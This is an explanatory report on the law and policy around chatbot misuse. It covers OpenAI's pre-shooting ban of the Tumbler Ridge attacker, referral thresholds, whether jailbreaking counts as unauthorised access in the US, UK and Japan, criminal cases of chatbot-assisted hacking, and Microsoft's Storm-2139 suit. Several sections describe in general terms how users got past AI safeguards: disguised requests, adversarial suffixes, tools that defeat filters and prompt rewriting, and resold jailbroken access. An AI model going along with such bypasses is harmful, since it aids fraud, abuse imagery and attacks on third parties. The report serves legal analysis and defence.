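The lawyer's objection is reasonable. A user's message can look different beside the chatbot reply that prompted it, for instance if the chatbot had agreed to write a crime story. OpenAI may have had legal or privacy reasons for leaving out the replies, but investigators should ask for the replies as soon as they can.

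### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old attacked people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada. Police alleged that the attacker killed eight people and injured about 25 before committing suicide, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. An automated system flagged it, and staff reviewed it for rule violations and a possible referral. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described this in a letter to Canada's AI minister. She wrote that OpenAI told nobody outside the company because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

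OpenAI's staff seem to have disagreed about the decision. The conversations described violent scenarios, and employees discussed whether to tell the police, according to ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's summary of the same report, adds that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity and that some wanted to contact Canadian police. The firm is an interested party, but OpenAI confirmed in a statement carried by Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* that it had considered a referral and decided that the account didn't meet the threshold.

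The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*. Once the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. The company told the police about that account too.

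O’Leary promised several changes:

- a direct point of contact with Canadian police;
- better detection of banned users who return;
- periodic checks on how sensitive the automated systems are;
- referrals of distressed users to help in their own area.

The most important change came several months before O'Leary's letter, when OpenAI brought in mental health, behavioural and police experts and made its criteria for referrals more flexible. She wrote that under the new criteria the company would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. "Several months" suggests that the criteria changed before the shooting, yet OpenAI still didn't refer the account. She doesn't mention any review of users OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. A provider that lowers its threshold should review its recent bans, starting with those that reviewers found hardest to decide.

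The case also shows a weakness in the word "imminent". An attack eight months away isn't imminent in the ordinary sense, so a reviewer who took the word literally could have ruled out a referral even for a fairly serious threat. OpenAI kept the word in its April statement but said it would now refer this account. Its written test is therefore a poor guide to which accounts it refers in practice.

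It is unclear whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Police might have visited and found weapons, or they might have had a short conversation and closed the file. The warning signs are also easier to see now that the outcome is known. OpenAI hasn't said how many other accounts that looked similar in June 2025 belonged to people who hurt nobody.

### The case for referring users earlier

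The best argument for a lower threshold is that a provider may be the only one to see a warning sign. The police can combine it with what they already know, such as earlier complaints or a gun licence. In Florida, the chats led officers to a woman who had been collecting evidence on her own. A wrong referral, unlike a murder, can often be put right with an apology.

The difficulty is that dangerous users are rare, so even a very accurate test mostly catches harmless people.

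#### Illustration: 10 million users

Suppose 1 user in 100,000 is dangerous, and a test catches 99% of dangerous users but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Among 10 million users, the test would catch 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless ones.

99 ÷ (99 + 10,000) ≈ 0.0098

Only about 1 flagged user in 100 is dangerous.

Human review improves these odds a great deal. Suppose reviewers clear 99% of the harmless people and refer 90% of the dangerous ones to the police. They would refer about 189 people, of whom 89 are dangerous. If the company lowers the threshold to be more cautious, reviewers might refer 95% of the dangerous people but clear only 95% of the harmless ones. They would then refer about 594 people, of whom 94 are dangerous. That is five more dangerous people than under the higher threshold, and 400 more harmless ones.

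These numbers are invented, and people will disagree about whether that trade is worth making. Much depends on what the police do next. Stopping five attacks might justify four hundred polite visits, but it would be much harder to justify keeping four hundred people in custody for 54 days.

#### Privacy and false reports

Referrals also require staff to read conversations that users thought were private. OpenAI limits reviewers' access and binds them to confidentiality, but strangers still read some chats that turn out to be harmless. With a lower threshold for referral, reviewers must read more borderline conversations.

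When OpenAI first described its referrals to the police, Futurism asked whether relying on people to judge tone undercut the company's claim that its AI can solve complex problems. It also asked how OpenAI would locate a user, and warned of swatting, in which someone fakes an emergency to send armed police to another person's home. An attacker could type threats while posing as the victim, or from the victim's stolen account. The provider should check for signs of a stolen account before referring a user, and tell the police how sure it is of the user's identity.

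#### What people stop telling chatbots

People also confide violent thoughts that they will never act on. If they expect a visit from the police, some will say nothing, and the chatbot can't calm them down or suggest a helpline. This loss is hard to measure because people who stay silent leave no record. Others may move to an open-weight model on their own computer, where no provider can see the conversation. Careful researchers and criminals are among the most likely to do this.

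A provider could reduce these harms without waiting until an attack is imminent. It could refer a user to the police when the chats identify a possible victim and describe a step outside the conversation, such as following someone or buying a weapon. The Florida messages met both conditions, since the man described his former girlfriend's schedule and the guns he said he had bought. In the first referral, the provider could include only what the police need to find and protect the people at risk. It could preserve the rest of the conversation but withhold it until a judge approves a warrant.

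A jailbreak by itself should carry little weight in that decision. It may show that the user is determined, but so are researchers, and the Florida man apparently did not need a jailbreak.

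## Charging the person who used the exploit

When a provider refers a user to the police, the police get an account name and some messages. To convict, a prosecutor has to prove that the defendant was the person using the account, that they did something the law forbids, and that they had the state of mind the offence requires. A jailbreak is seldom a crime in itself. It may help to prove the user's state of mind, but it doesn't identify the user.

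### What the charge could be

A prosecutor's simplest option is to charge the crime the user committed using the chatbot's answer. If someone uses the answer to cheat a pensioner or break into a company's server, ordinary fraud and hacking laws apply, and the prosecutor may never need to mention the chatbot.

Some laws also forbid making a harmful tool, even if nobody uses it. Japan's Penal Code sets a maximum of three years in prison for anyone who, without good reason, makes malware to run on other people's computers. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 forbids making a program with the intent that someone use it to commit certain computer crimes. US federal law has no general ban on writing malware, so prosecutors there usually need to prove an attack, an attempt or a conspiracy.

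In other cases, making or keeping the answer is itself a crime. In England and Wales, it is illegal to make a sexual image of a child that looks like a photograph, even if a computer generated it. Under the UK's Terrorism Act 2000, a person who records information likely to be useful to a terrorist can go to prison for up to 15 years unless they have a reasonable excuse. Someone who gets a chatbot to write bomb instructions and saves them could therefore be guilty without buying any components. US federal law on bomb instructions is narrower and mainly punishes people who pass them on intending or knowing that someone will use them for violence.

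Finally, a prosecutor could argue that getting past the safeguard was unauthorised access to the provider's computers. This is the only charge that makes the jailbreak itself the crime, and lawyers disagree about whether it would work.

### Whether a jailbreak is unauthorised access

#### United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal law against hacking. Its most relevant provision applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and obtains information by doing so. The provision covers practically every computer connected to the internet. A chatbot's users have permission to use it, so the dispute is over what counts as exceeding that permission.

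The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, was paid to look up information in a police database. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The justices ruled six to three that he had not broken the CFAA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Under the ruling, a user exceeds authorised access by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, but not by using a permitted area for a forbidden purpose.

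*Van Buren* makes it hard to build a criminal case on a breach of a chatbot's terms of use alone. But *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) points out that the justices did not say only technical barriers count as gates on access. They also had no reason to consider whether a safety classifier is a gate.

The law professor Ido Kilovaty argues in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024) that jailbreaking can be a crime. Like several legal writers, he uses the term "prompt injection" for what are mostly jailbreaks. He argues that safeguards are code that separates permitted answers from forbidden ones, so a user who knowingly gets round them has entered an area that the provider closed. In his view, the answer counts as information even though the model wrote it on the spot. He also thinks an elaborate prompt, such as one ending in a string of symbols that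 researchers designed to confuse the model, shows that the user acted deliberately.

Kilovaty compares this to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a field such as a website's search box and gets back records they shouldn't be able to see. Lawyers generally accept that SQL injection is illegal.

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) takes the opposite view, that it is "a stretch" to call jailbreaking a model hacking. Someone who rewords a question to get an answer the model's maker wanted withheld hasn't stolen a password or broken through any code. The same goes for a user who retrains a downloaded open-weight model to remove its safeguards, because the maker has already handed over the whole model. A user who then uses the answer to break into someone else's website may well violate the CFAA, but because of the break-in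 rather than the jailbreak.

In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar take a position between these. They find "a reasonable case" for liability but think courts could read the law more narrowly. Much depends on whether a language model has separate "areas", as a server has folders. They also explore a free-speech defence, since most jailbreaks are written in ordinary English. Companies have already described such prompting as hacking in court. In a 2024 filing in a copyright dispute, OpenAI said that the New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts.

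The narrow reading seems closer to *Van Buren*. SQL injection exposes stored records that the attacker had no right to see, whereas a jailbroken chatbot answers from the same model that everyone else uses. Its safeguards screen requests by content, not by who sends them. The legal site Lawfare points to a footnote in *Van Buren* suggesting that a gate may depend on authentication, such as a password check. Kilovaty concedes that the scholar Orin Kerr's distinction between a "real barrier" and a "speed bump" is difficult to apply to AI.

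Kilovaty's reading would also catch many harmless people. Suppose a classifier blocks a programmer's routine debugging question by mistake, and she rewords it until the model answers. She has deliberately got round a safeguard and obtained information. With a safety margin as wide as Fable 5's, this probably happens every day. Kilovaty (2025), in *Hacking Generative AI*, proposes prosecuting only the most harmful cases. That would spare the programmer, but only because prosecutors chose to leave her alone. (US charging policy already limits cases based on breaches of terms of service, according to WSGR's *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (2022).)

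The access argument is much stronger when the user has also got past a login. Mythos 5, for example, is open only to approved organisations, so a criminal who reached it through a hospital's stolen account would have bypassed an ordinary access control. The stolen login would support the charge whether or not the jailbreak did. Microsoft's civil suit over the network it calls Storm-2139 includes allegations about stolen credentials.

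The CFAA also forbids intentionally damaging a computer by knowingly sending a program or command. An ordinary jailbreak leaves the provider's machines unchanged, so this provision rarely applies.

Even if a court accepted Kilovaty's argument, a first offence would often be a misdemeanour, with a maximum of one year in prison. It becomes a felony if the user acted for financial gain or to further another crime, or if the information was worth more than $5,000. Kilovaty notes that the CFAA doesn't distinguish dangerous information from merely confidential information. The $5,000 threshold would be hard to apply to a page of malware, which lacks the obvious price that a stolen customer list may have.

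#### The UK and Japan

Under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act, it is a crime to make a computer do something in order to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Authorisation depends on whether someone entitled to control the data had agreed to access "of the kind in question", a test that may let prosecutors charge more conduct than *Van Buren* does. In a 1999 extradition case, an American Express employee had permission to open some customers' accounts but had opened others. The House of Lords held that permission for some accounts did not cover the rest.

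A prosecutor could similarly argue that a provider agrees to give some answers and not others. But the court would have to accept that an answer that didn't exist until the user asked for it was data held in a computer. It would also need proof that the user knew the provider had not agreed to give that answer, and a refusal followed by an answer is weak evidence of that. No English court seems to have ruled on the point.

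Japan's unauthorised access law is narrower. It covers entering another person's login details over a network, or sending a computer something that gets round a check on such details. A Tokyo District Court judgment (2026) shows a typical charge. The defendant's unidentified accomplices had logged in to a securities company's server ten times in under two hours, using ten customers' IDs and passwords. The court gave the defendant a suspended three-year prison sentence for this and a securities offence. A safety classifier doesn't check anyone's ID or password, so a jailbreak alone almost certainly falls outside this law.

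### Four people and one chatbot

Suppose a chatbot refuses to write messages that pretend to come from a bank.

- Ana finds a way past the refusal, reads the message and closes her laptop.
- Bruno gets the same message in the same way, sends it to 500 people and takes £20,000 from those who reply.
- Carla writes her own message, sends it to 500 people and also takes £20,000.
- Dan posts the jailbreak on a public forum and sends no messages to anyone.

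| | United States | England and Wales | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A CFAA charge is possible but weak | A charge of unauthorised access is possible but untested | Almost certainly no crime |
| Bruno | Wire fraud | Fraud | Fraud |
| Carla | Wire fraud | Fraud | Fraud |
| Dan | Probably no crime unless he meant to help with one | Possibly a crime, if he intended or knew enough | Possibly aiding a fraud, if someone commits one |

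Ana's legal position depends on what she asked for. If the chatbot had given her bomb instructions and she had saved them in England, she could face a terrorism charge. The charge would be for having the instructions, so it would be the same if she had copied them from a book.

Bruno and Carla have committed the same crime, and their victims have lost the same amount. Bruno's chat may make his case easier to prove, because it shows him preparing the message. English courts treat a fraud as more serious if it involved significant planning, so a prosecutor might ask for a longer sentence for Bruno. But it would be odd to punish him more than Carla for planning if he pasted in a prompt from social media and she spent a week polishing her text.

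Dan is the hardest case. The UK's Fraud Act 2006 forbids supplying something knowing that it is designed for fraud, or intending it to be used for fraud. A jailbreak that works on any subject isn't designed for fraud, so the prosecutor would have to prove intent. That would be fairly easy if Dan posted it among advice on which pensioners to target, but close to impossible if he posted it in a discussion of AI safety after the provider had announced a fix.

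Japanese prosecutors would face a similar problem. In 2011 Japan's Supreme Court cleared the developer of Winny, a file-sharing program, of aiding copyright infringement. Many people had used Winny to break the law, but the court was not convinced that the developer had recognised that such widespread misuse was likely. In the United States, Dan could also argue that the post was protected speech.

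### The cases so far

The best-documented cases come from Japan and Australia. The table gives the latest stage in the reports on each.

| Suspect | Charge | Stage | Did the suspect get past a safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryuki Hayashi, 25, arrested May 2024 | Making malware | Convicted October 2024, with a suspended sentence | Accounts conflict |
| Three boys aged 14 to 16, Rakuten Mobile, arrested February 2025 | Unauthorised access and computer fraud | Arrested | No report of it |
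| Boy of 17, Kaikatsu Club, arrested December 2025 | Unauthorised access and fraudulent obstruction of business | Arrested, and admitted the charges | Police believe he hid his purpose from ChatGPT |
| Boy of 15, Bandai Channel, arrested June 2026 | Obstruction of business | Arrested, and admitted the allegations | No report of it |
| Man of 40, Sydney courts, charged April 2025 | Four counts of accessing restricted data | Pleaded not guilty; adjourned in September 2026 | No report of it |

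Japanese family courts hear most cases against minors in private, so the public may never learn how the three cases involving boys ended.

#### Ryuki Hayashi

Hayashi, a former factory worker with no background in computing, told police he wanted to earn easy money. In March 2023 he used AI tools to put together a program that would encrypt a victim's files and demand a ransom. He never obtained a component needed to make it usable, and police believe it harmed nobody. The Tokyo District Court sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for four (Dissent, 2024, *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware*). Prosecutors had asked for four years, which is above the maximum for making malware, so the case probably included other charges. Police had first arrested him for allegedly using false identification to get a SIM card.

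Police said the defendant had learned online how to word roundabout questions and asked many of them to get past the chatbots' safeguards, The Japan Times reported. But FRIDAY DIGITAL's *A 25-year-old IT amateur man “abused ‘wild generation AI'* described a "wild" AI of unknown origin with no restrictions. Prosecutors said at his trial that he had used an "unofficial version of ChatGPT", according to Trend Micro's *生成AIでランサムウェアを作成した容疑者の摘発事例を考察* (2024).

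These accounts may all be partly true. The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Japanese arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (2024) reported that he combined answers from several systems, so he could have tricked one and found another with no safeguards. The prosecutors' phrase doesn't make clear what he did either. Trend Micro describes underground services that add a jailbreak to a customer's request and pass it to OpenAI's models, and someone using one of those would be relying on a stranger's bypass. The court could convict him either way, because the crime was making the malware.

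#### The teenagers

The Rakuten Mobile suspects allegedly logged in to the phone company's systems with stolen IDs and passwords, opened contracts in other people's names and sold them. AFP's *Japanese teens arrested for using ChatGPT to create illegal phone contracts* (2025) relayed reports of at least 2,500 contracts, worth about $50,000 in cryptocurrency. Trend Micro says the suspects used a chatbot to make their program faster and more efficient. That wouldn't require a jailbreak, because speeding up a program that fills in forms looks like ordinary programming.

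Police say a schoolboy in Osaka and an accomplice took about 7.25 million membership records from the operator of Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafes. Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) reports that, according to police, he got ChatGPT to write and modify his program by avoiding direct language about cyberattacks. Kyodo News' *17-yr-old suspected of carrying out cyberattack with AI help in Japan* (2025) also reports that he is believed to have concealed his true intention.

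This is the clearest allegation of a bypass in the five cases, but it describes something much milder than a universal jailbreak. The suspect may only have left out the reason for his request. If ChatGPT would have written the same code for any programmer who asked, there was no safeguard to get past. He had also won an award in a cybersecurity competition, so he might have managed without the chatbot.

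The boy in the Bandai Channel case allegedly cancelled more than 46,000 subscriptions to an anime streaming service. Automaton's *15-year-old arrested in Japan over alleged cyberattacks on Bandai Namco* reports that he found the flaw himself by studying the service's data traffic and then used ChatGPT to write a program that exploited it.

#### The Sydney court records

Police say that a Sydney man downloaded almost 9,000 sensitive documents from a New South Wales court website in early 2025, including orders that protect people from violence. Prosecutors allege that ChatGPT helped him write scripts for bulk downloading, according to Information Age's *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach* (2026). People often write such scripts for lawful reasons, and no report suggests that he had to trick the chatbot. His lawyer told the court that he may not dispute doing some of what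 prosecutors allege. But the defence says that prosecutors must prove he knew his access was unauthorised, not just that he was reckless about it.

#### No conviction for the bypass itself

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly reported conviction based on getting past an AI model's safeguards. The closest case is Hayashi's, but the court convicted him of making malware. Some cases may have gone unreported, especially those involving minors. Still, the lack of convictions makes sense, because prosecutors who can prove a break-in have little reason to add an untested charge about a chatbot, and their case is weak if they can prove only the jailbreak.

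### Chat logs as evidence

Police can get a suspect's chats from the suspect's own devices or from the provider. In Sydney, they searched a home under a warrant and took two laptops. Investigators should try to get both copies, because the provider's is harder for a suspect to alter or delete, and one on a laptop helps link the chats to the laptop's owner.

Getting the provider's copy takes longer when the provider is in another country. Police in Japan usually have to send a formal request through the US authorities, which can take months. Britain and Australia have agreements with the United States that let them send some orders directly to American companies. In either case, investigators should ask the provider early to preserve the records.

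A US federal court needs enough evidence to support a finding that a record is what the prosecutor says it is. Someone at the provider can certify that the chats came from its systems, and a matching hash shows that nobody has changed the file since. Neither step proves who typed the messages, so investigators compare login times, internet addresses and payment details with the suspect's movements and devices. They also look for messages about things few other people would know. The Bandai Channel suspect changed his internet address about 30 times, but police identified him from communication records and other evidence.

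If the log lacks the chatbot's replies, an expert can't reliably recreate them by running the prompts again, because the model may answer differently each time and the provider may have since blocked the jailbreak. Long logs also cause practical problems. The defence lawyer in Sydney estimated that prosecutors were proposing more than 10,000 pages of exhibits.

Suspects sometimes ask a chatbot for legal advice, and it isn't clear how far the law protects those chats. A federal judge in Manhattan ruled in February 2026 that such chats don't get the same protection as conversations with a lawyer, according to PYMNTS's *Federal Judge Rules AI Chatbot Conversations Can Be Seized as Evidence* (2026). The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) reported that four months later, a New York state judge blocked a demand for a man's ChatGPT records because they were legal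 research for a lawsuit. That demand came from a private opponent in a business dispute, so the ruling may not help someone whose chats the police want.

#### What a disguised request shows

A disguised request can be good evidence that the user expected the chatbot to refuse a plain one. It is weaker evidence that the user meant to commit a crime, since novelists, security engineers and curious people disguise requests too.

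A disguised request is stronger evidence of criminal intent when other facts support it. A prosecutor would want to show that the user named a real target, already had stolen passwords, or ran the code within hours of getting it. The Kaikatsu suspect allegedly announced his attack in advance and reported its success live on social media. Those posts would be far better evidence of his intent than his careful wording. A plain request doesn't prove innocence, since the man in the Florida stalking case apparently disguised nothing.

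The Sydney defendant's lawyer said that his client had asked ChatGPT whether "what was done was unauthorised", or a crime. A prosecutor may present this as a sign of a guilty conscience, and the defence may present it as honest doubt. Its weight as evidence also depends on when he asked. If he asked before the downloads, he at least suspected a problem when he made them. The wording suggests that he asked afterwards, which would make the question much weaker evidence of what he knew at the time.

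### Whether prosecution deters

People often defend prosecution as a way to deter others from misusing chatbots. It deters them only if the police can identify and reach offenders, and if potential offenders expect to be punished and can't easily switch to another tool.

The police identified all seven suspects in the table, but such tables leave out offenders who escape, so they don't show how often police succeed. Chance also played a part. Police came across Hayashi's program after arresting him over a SIM card, and the Kaikatsu suspect was discovered during an investigation into other minors. Bandai Namco went to the police itself. None of these reports mentions a tip from an AI company.

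Offenders abroad are harder to prosecute. All seven suspects seem to have lived in the country that pursued them. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, a tool that lets AI agents carry out attacks. A hacker who works for a foreign government has little reason to fear prosecution in Tokyo or London.

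Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of the sentence does. Most deterrence research concerns crimes such as burglary and drink-driving, so this finding may not apply exactly to crimes committed with jailbreaks.

#### Illustration: the chance of punishment

Suppose the police identify 20% of offenders and can arrest half of those, and the courts punish 80% of the people arrested.

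0.20 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.08

An offender then faces an 8% chance of punishment. If offenders start using accounts in other people's names and the police identify only 5% of them, the chance falls to 2%. Sentences would have to become four times as long to keep the average punishment the same. If Nagin is right, even sentences that long wouldn't restore the deterrent effect.

Five of the seven suspects were under 18. The threat of a sentence is a particularly poor way to deter people like them, judging by what two of them told police. The Kaikatsu suspect said it was fun to find flaws, and the Bandai Channel suspect said he did it because he could. Neither seems to have considered the risk of prison. These cases don't show that most people who misuse chatbots are teenagers, since teenagers who boast online may just be the easiest to catch.

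The closest evidence comes from "booters", websites that charge a small fee to knock other people's computers offline and have many young customers. Ben Collier and colleagues' *Booting the Booters* (2019) compared five years of attack data with the dates of police action. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect on the number of attacks. But when the FBI shut down several booters at once in December 2018 and made arrests, attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks. Removing the services reduced attacks more than punishing individuals did, though only temporarily.

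In mid-2026, it was less clear than it is now whether offenders could easily switch tools. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that underground markets were selling jailbroken versions of leading models, but that hackers still preferred Claude and ChatGPT because open models took more skill and computing power to run. That gave prosecutors some hope, because customers of large providers leave records.

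On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to hacking tools for AI agents, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Attackers who run an open model themselves leave no chats with a provider, and those who buy resold access leave chats under someone else's account. The NCSC didn't say how many of the attackers had moved from ordinary accounts, and some may never have had one. Still, its report is strong evidence that attackers now have workable alternatives to ordinary accounts.

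The argument for deterrence is therefore weakest for skilled criminals and foreign groups, who can hide, stay out of reach and change tools. It is somewhat stronger for amateurs who use a chatbot under their own names. Even if prosecution deters no one else, it can stop the offender and help victims recover their money.

An early warning may deter amateurs more than a harsh sentence. Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements telling would-be customers of booter services, which sell denial-of-service attacks, that such attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues found that growth in attacks on UK targets stalled during the campaign. AI providers could similarly show a short legal warning to users who repeatedly ask for help breaking into other people's systems. They would have to word it mildly, since many recipients would be programmers with a harmless question.

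## Civil suits against sellers of bypass tools and against providers

A provider can sue to stop someone from misusing its model, without waiting for a prosecutor. In the United States, the claimant in most civil cases has to show only that its version is more likely than not to be true, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The claimant chooses whom to sue, and can ask a judge for an urgent order before the defendants know about the case. A civil court can order people to stop and to pay, but it can't imprison them for what they did. Victims can sue the provider in the same courts.

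### What a court order adds to a ban

A provider can ban accounts on its own service, but the seller of a bypass tool usually runs a website elsewhere. In May 2026 a federal judge in New York addressed this problem by letting Microsoft seize the domain name of a group accused of selling certificates that make malware look trustworthy. Internet Cases (2026) notes that Microsoft had already revoked more than 200 certificates without stopping the group, and the judge treated that failure as a reason to allow the seizure.

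Claimants can also sue unidentified people as "John Does" and use the court's powers to demand records that reveal their names. If the defendants never respond, the judge can enter a default judgment, which gives the claimant a win without a trial. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia granted Microsoft a default judgment and a permanent injunction against two John Does in its *Order* (2021).

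### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In July 2024, Microsoft's AI incident team discovered that someone was using a customer's stolen API key to make sexualised images of celebrities. An API key is a string that a program sends with each request to identify the customer. The team revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board, as Microsoft recounted in May 2025.

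Microsoft filed suit in Virginia against ten unidentified people on 19 December 2024. The case became public on 10 January 2025, when court filings showed that a judge had authorised Microsoft to seize a website, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on 27 February, names four people who appear to live in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The claims below are Microsoft's allegations, and no court seems to have decided whether they are true.

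Virginia is a useful place to sue someone in Iran because the organisations that manage .org and .net addresses are based there. A judge can order them to hand over a website's address without the owner's cooperation.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the group into three roles.

- **Creators** wrote the tools. One was an app with a simple form for requesting images, so that people who couldn't program could use a stolen key. Another was a server that passed requests from the app to Microsoft and returned the images.
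- **Resellers** adapted the tools and sold access, often at several price levels, with instructions for making forbidden images.
- **Users** made thousands of harmful images, many of them sexual.

The roles overlap. Microsoft's chart of the group lists the defendant in Iran as a reseller, but according to the complaint, this person also controlled the website and code for the image app.

The keys belonged to paying customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Some customers had left theirs exposed in public, though Microsoft says in the complaint that it doesn't know how the group got all of them.

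Once inside, users still had to get past Microsoft's content filters. The app showed them when a filter had rejected a prompt, and tried to stop Microsoft's system from rewriting prompts to make them safer. Users revised blocked prompts and shared the methods that worked. The group therefore allegedly got in with stolen keys and, separately, jailbroke the image generator.

### The seven claims

The table lists Microsoft's claims and the facts the company says support them. The last column is an assessment of how well each claim would fit someone who instead pays for an account and only writes a clever prompt.

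| Claim | Facts that Microsoft alleges | Fit with a paying user |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) | Defendants used stolen keys to enter computers open only to authenticated customers, costing Microsoft more than $5,000 in a year | Doubtful, because the user has permission to log in |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), section 1201(a)(1): getting round a technical lock on a copyrighted work | They used stolen keys and altered requests to reach Microsoft's copyrighted software, and got round its content filters | Only the part about filters could apply, and it is untested |
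| DMCA, section 1201(a)(2): supplying tools for that purpose | Five defendants supplied tools and services designed mainly to get round Microsoft's locks | None, unless the user also supplies a tool |
| Lanham Act: misleading people about where a product comes from | Harmful images carried hidden data naming Microsoft as their source | Weak, because Microsoft's own system adds the data |
| Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO) | The group worked together to commit wire fraud and fraud with stolen keys | None, because the user has no stolen keys and no group |
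| Trespass to chattels: interfering with someone's property | Defendants used Microsoft's computers without permission, burdening them and costing the company time and money | Doubtful, because the user may use the computers |
| Tortious interference: disrupting someone's contracts | Defendants knew of customers' contracts with Microsoft and used up the money in their accounts | None, because users spend their own money |

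Microsoft's claims differ by defendant. It accuses the defendant in Hong Kong of supplying tools and of racketeering, but not of entering Microsoft's computers. That person's version of the server was built for Google's cloud service, apparently with stolen Google keys.

The two DMCA claims matter most for jailbreaks. Section 1201 of the DMCA is best known for protecting the digital locks on films, games and software, and it exempts some security research. Microsoft argues that the software behind its cloud service is a copyrighted work and that API keys are the lock. A court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, and Microsoft alleges at least 2,500 acts. Damages for 2,500 acts would total between $500,000 and $6.25 million, and Microsoft would not have to prove its losses.

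Even the argument about stolen keys is open to dispute. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a federal court in New York held that using someone else's valid password did not circumvent a lock, because the lock had worked as designed. Other courts have disagreed. Microsoft's case may be stronger than I.M.S.'s because Microsoft says the tools also altered requests, for example to send images to an address the customer hadn't chosen.

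The argument about filters could apply much more widely. Microsoft says in one sentence that by getting round the filters, the defendants reached "portions of Microsoft's Azure software that would have otherwise been denied". If a court accepted this, a customer who jailbreaks a chatbot through her own account might be breaking copyright law. But a jailbreak gets her an answer rather than a copy of the software, and the same software handles her request whether or not the filter blocks it. Microsoft doesn't explain which portions the defendants could reach only by getting past the filters.

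### Why the case says little about ordinary jailbreaks

Microsoft is suing three users, apparently in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, who gained access to its service but don't seem to have made anything that broke its rules. It accuses no defendant solely of writing a clever prompt. A judge could therefore rule for Microsoft on all seven claims because of the stolen keys, without deciding whether a jailbreak is unlawful.

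Microsoft's simplest claim against a paying user would be breach of contract, because its customer agreement forbids customers to "work around any technical limitations" in a product. It would struggle to recover much money unless it could show a real loss. Microsoft didn't bring this claim against the Storm-2139 defendants. They were allegedly using other people's accounts, so Microsoft may have had no contract with them to enforce.

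The way the case ends could also limit its value as a precedent. The order to seize the website was provisional, and defendants in Iran or Vietnam may never appear in court. If Microsoft wins by default, no opposing lawyer will have challenged its reading of the DMCA.

### What the suit achieved

The seizure is the clearest result. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of cases that runs to June 2026, mentions no damages, final judgment or arrests for Storm-2139. There seems to be no public report of criminal charges against the group either.

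Criminal charges may still follow. Microsoft identified one suspect in Illinois and another in Florida but withheld their names. It dropped its claims against the Illinois suspect in case prosecutors brought charges, but kept the right to sue again. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI tools used in celebrity deepfake scheme* described the criminal investigations as pending, though Microsoft called them only "potential". Microsoft also said it was preparing referrals to police in the United States and abroad.

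Other Microsoft cases have led to punishment, sometimes slowly. In November 2024 the company announced that it had seized 240 domains from a group that sold phishing kits, and 15 months later an Egyptian court sentenced members of the group to two to three years in prison. Microsoft sued Storm-2139 almost two years ago.

Microsoft says the seizure was a powerful deterrent. As evidence, it says members of Storm-2139 speculated about the case, posted the personal details of Microsoft's lawyers online, and sent the lawyers emails blaming each other. The emails helped investigators and suggest that people were frightened, but they don't show that anyone made fewer abusive images. Microsoft reports that its action against another group, which sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts, cut fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%, but it gives no such figure for Storm-2139.

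### The North Carolina suit against OpenAI

In autumn 2026 James Gates, who works in cybersecurity in North Carolina, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT helped his wife for months as she planned to poison him. About a week after he filed the suit in San Francisco, a grand jury indicted her on charges including attempted first-degree murder. These details come from 凤凰网's *美国男子起诉OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Ars Technica report. No court has decided either case.

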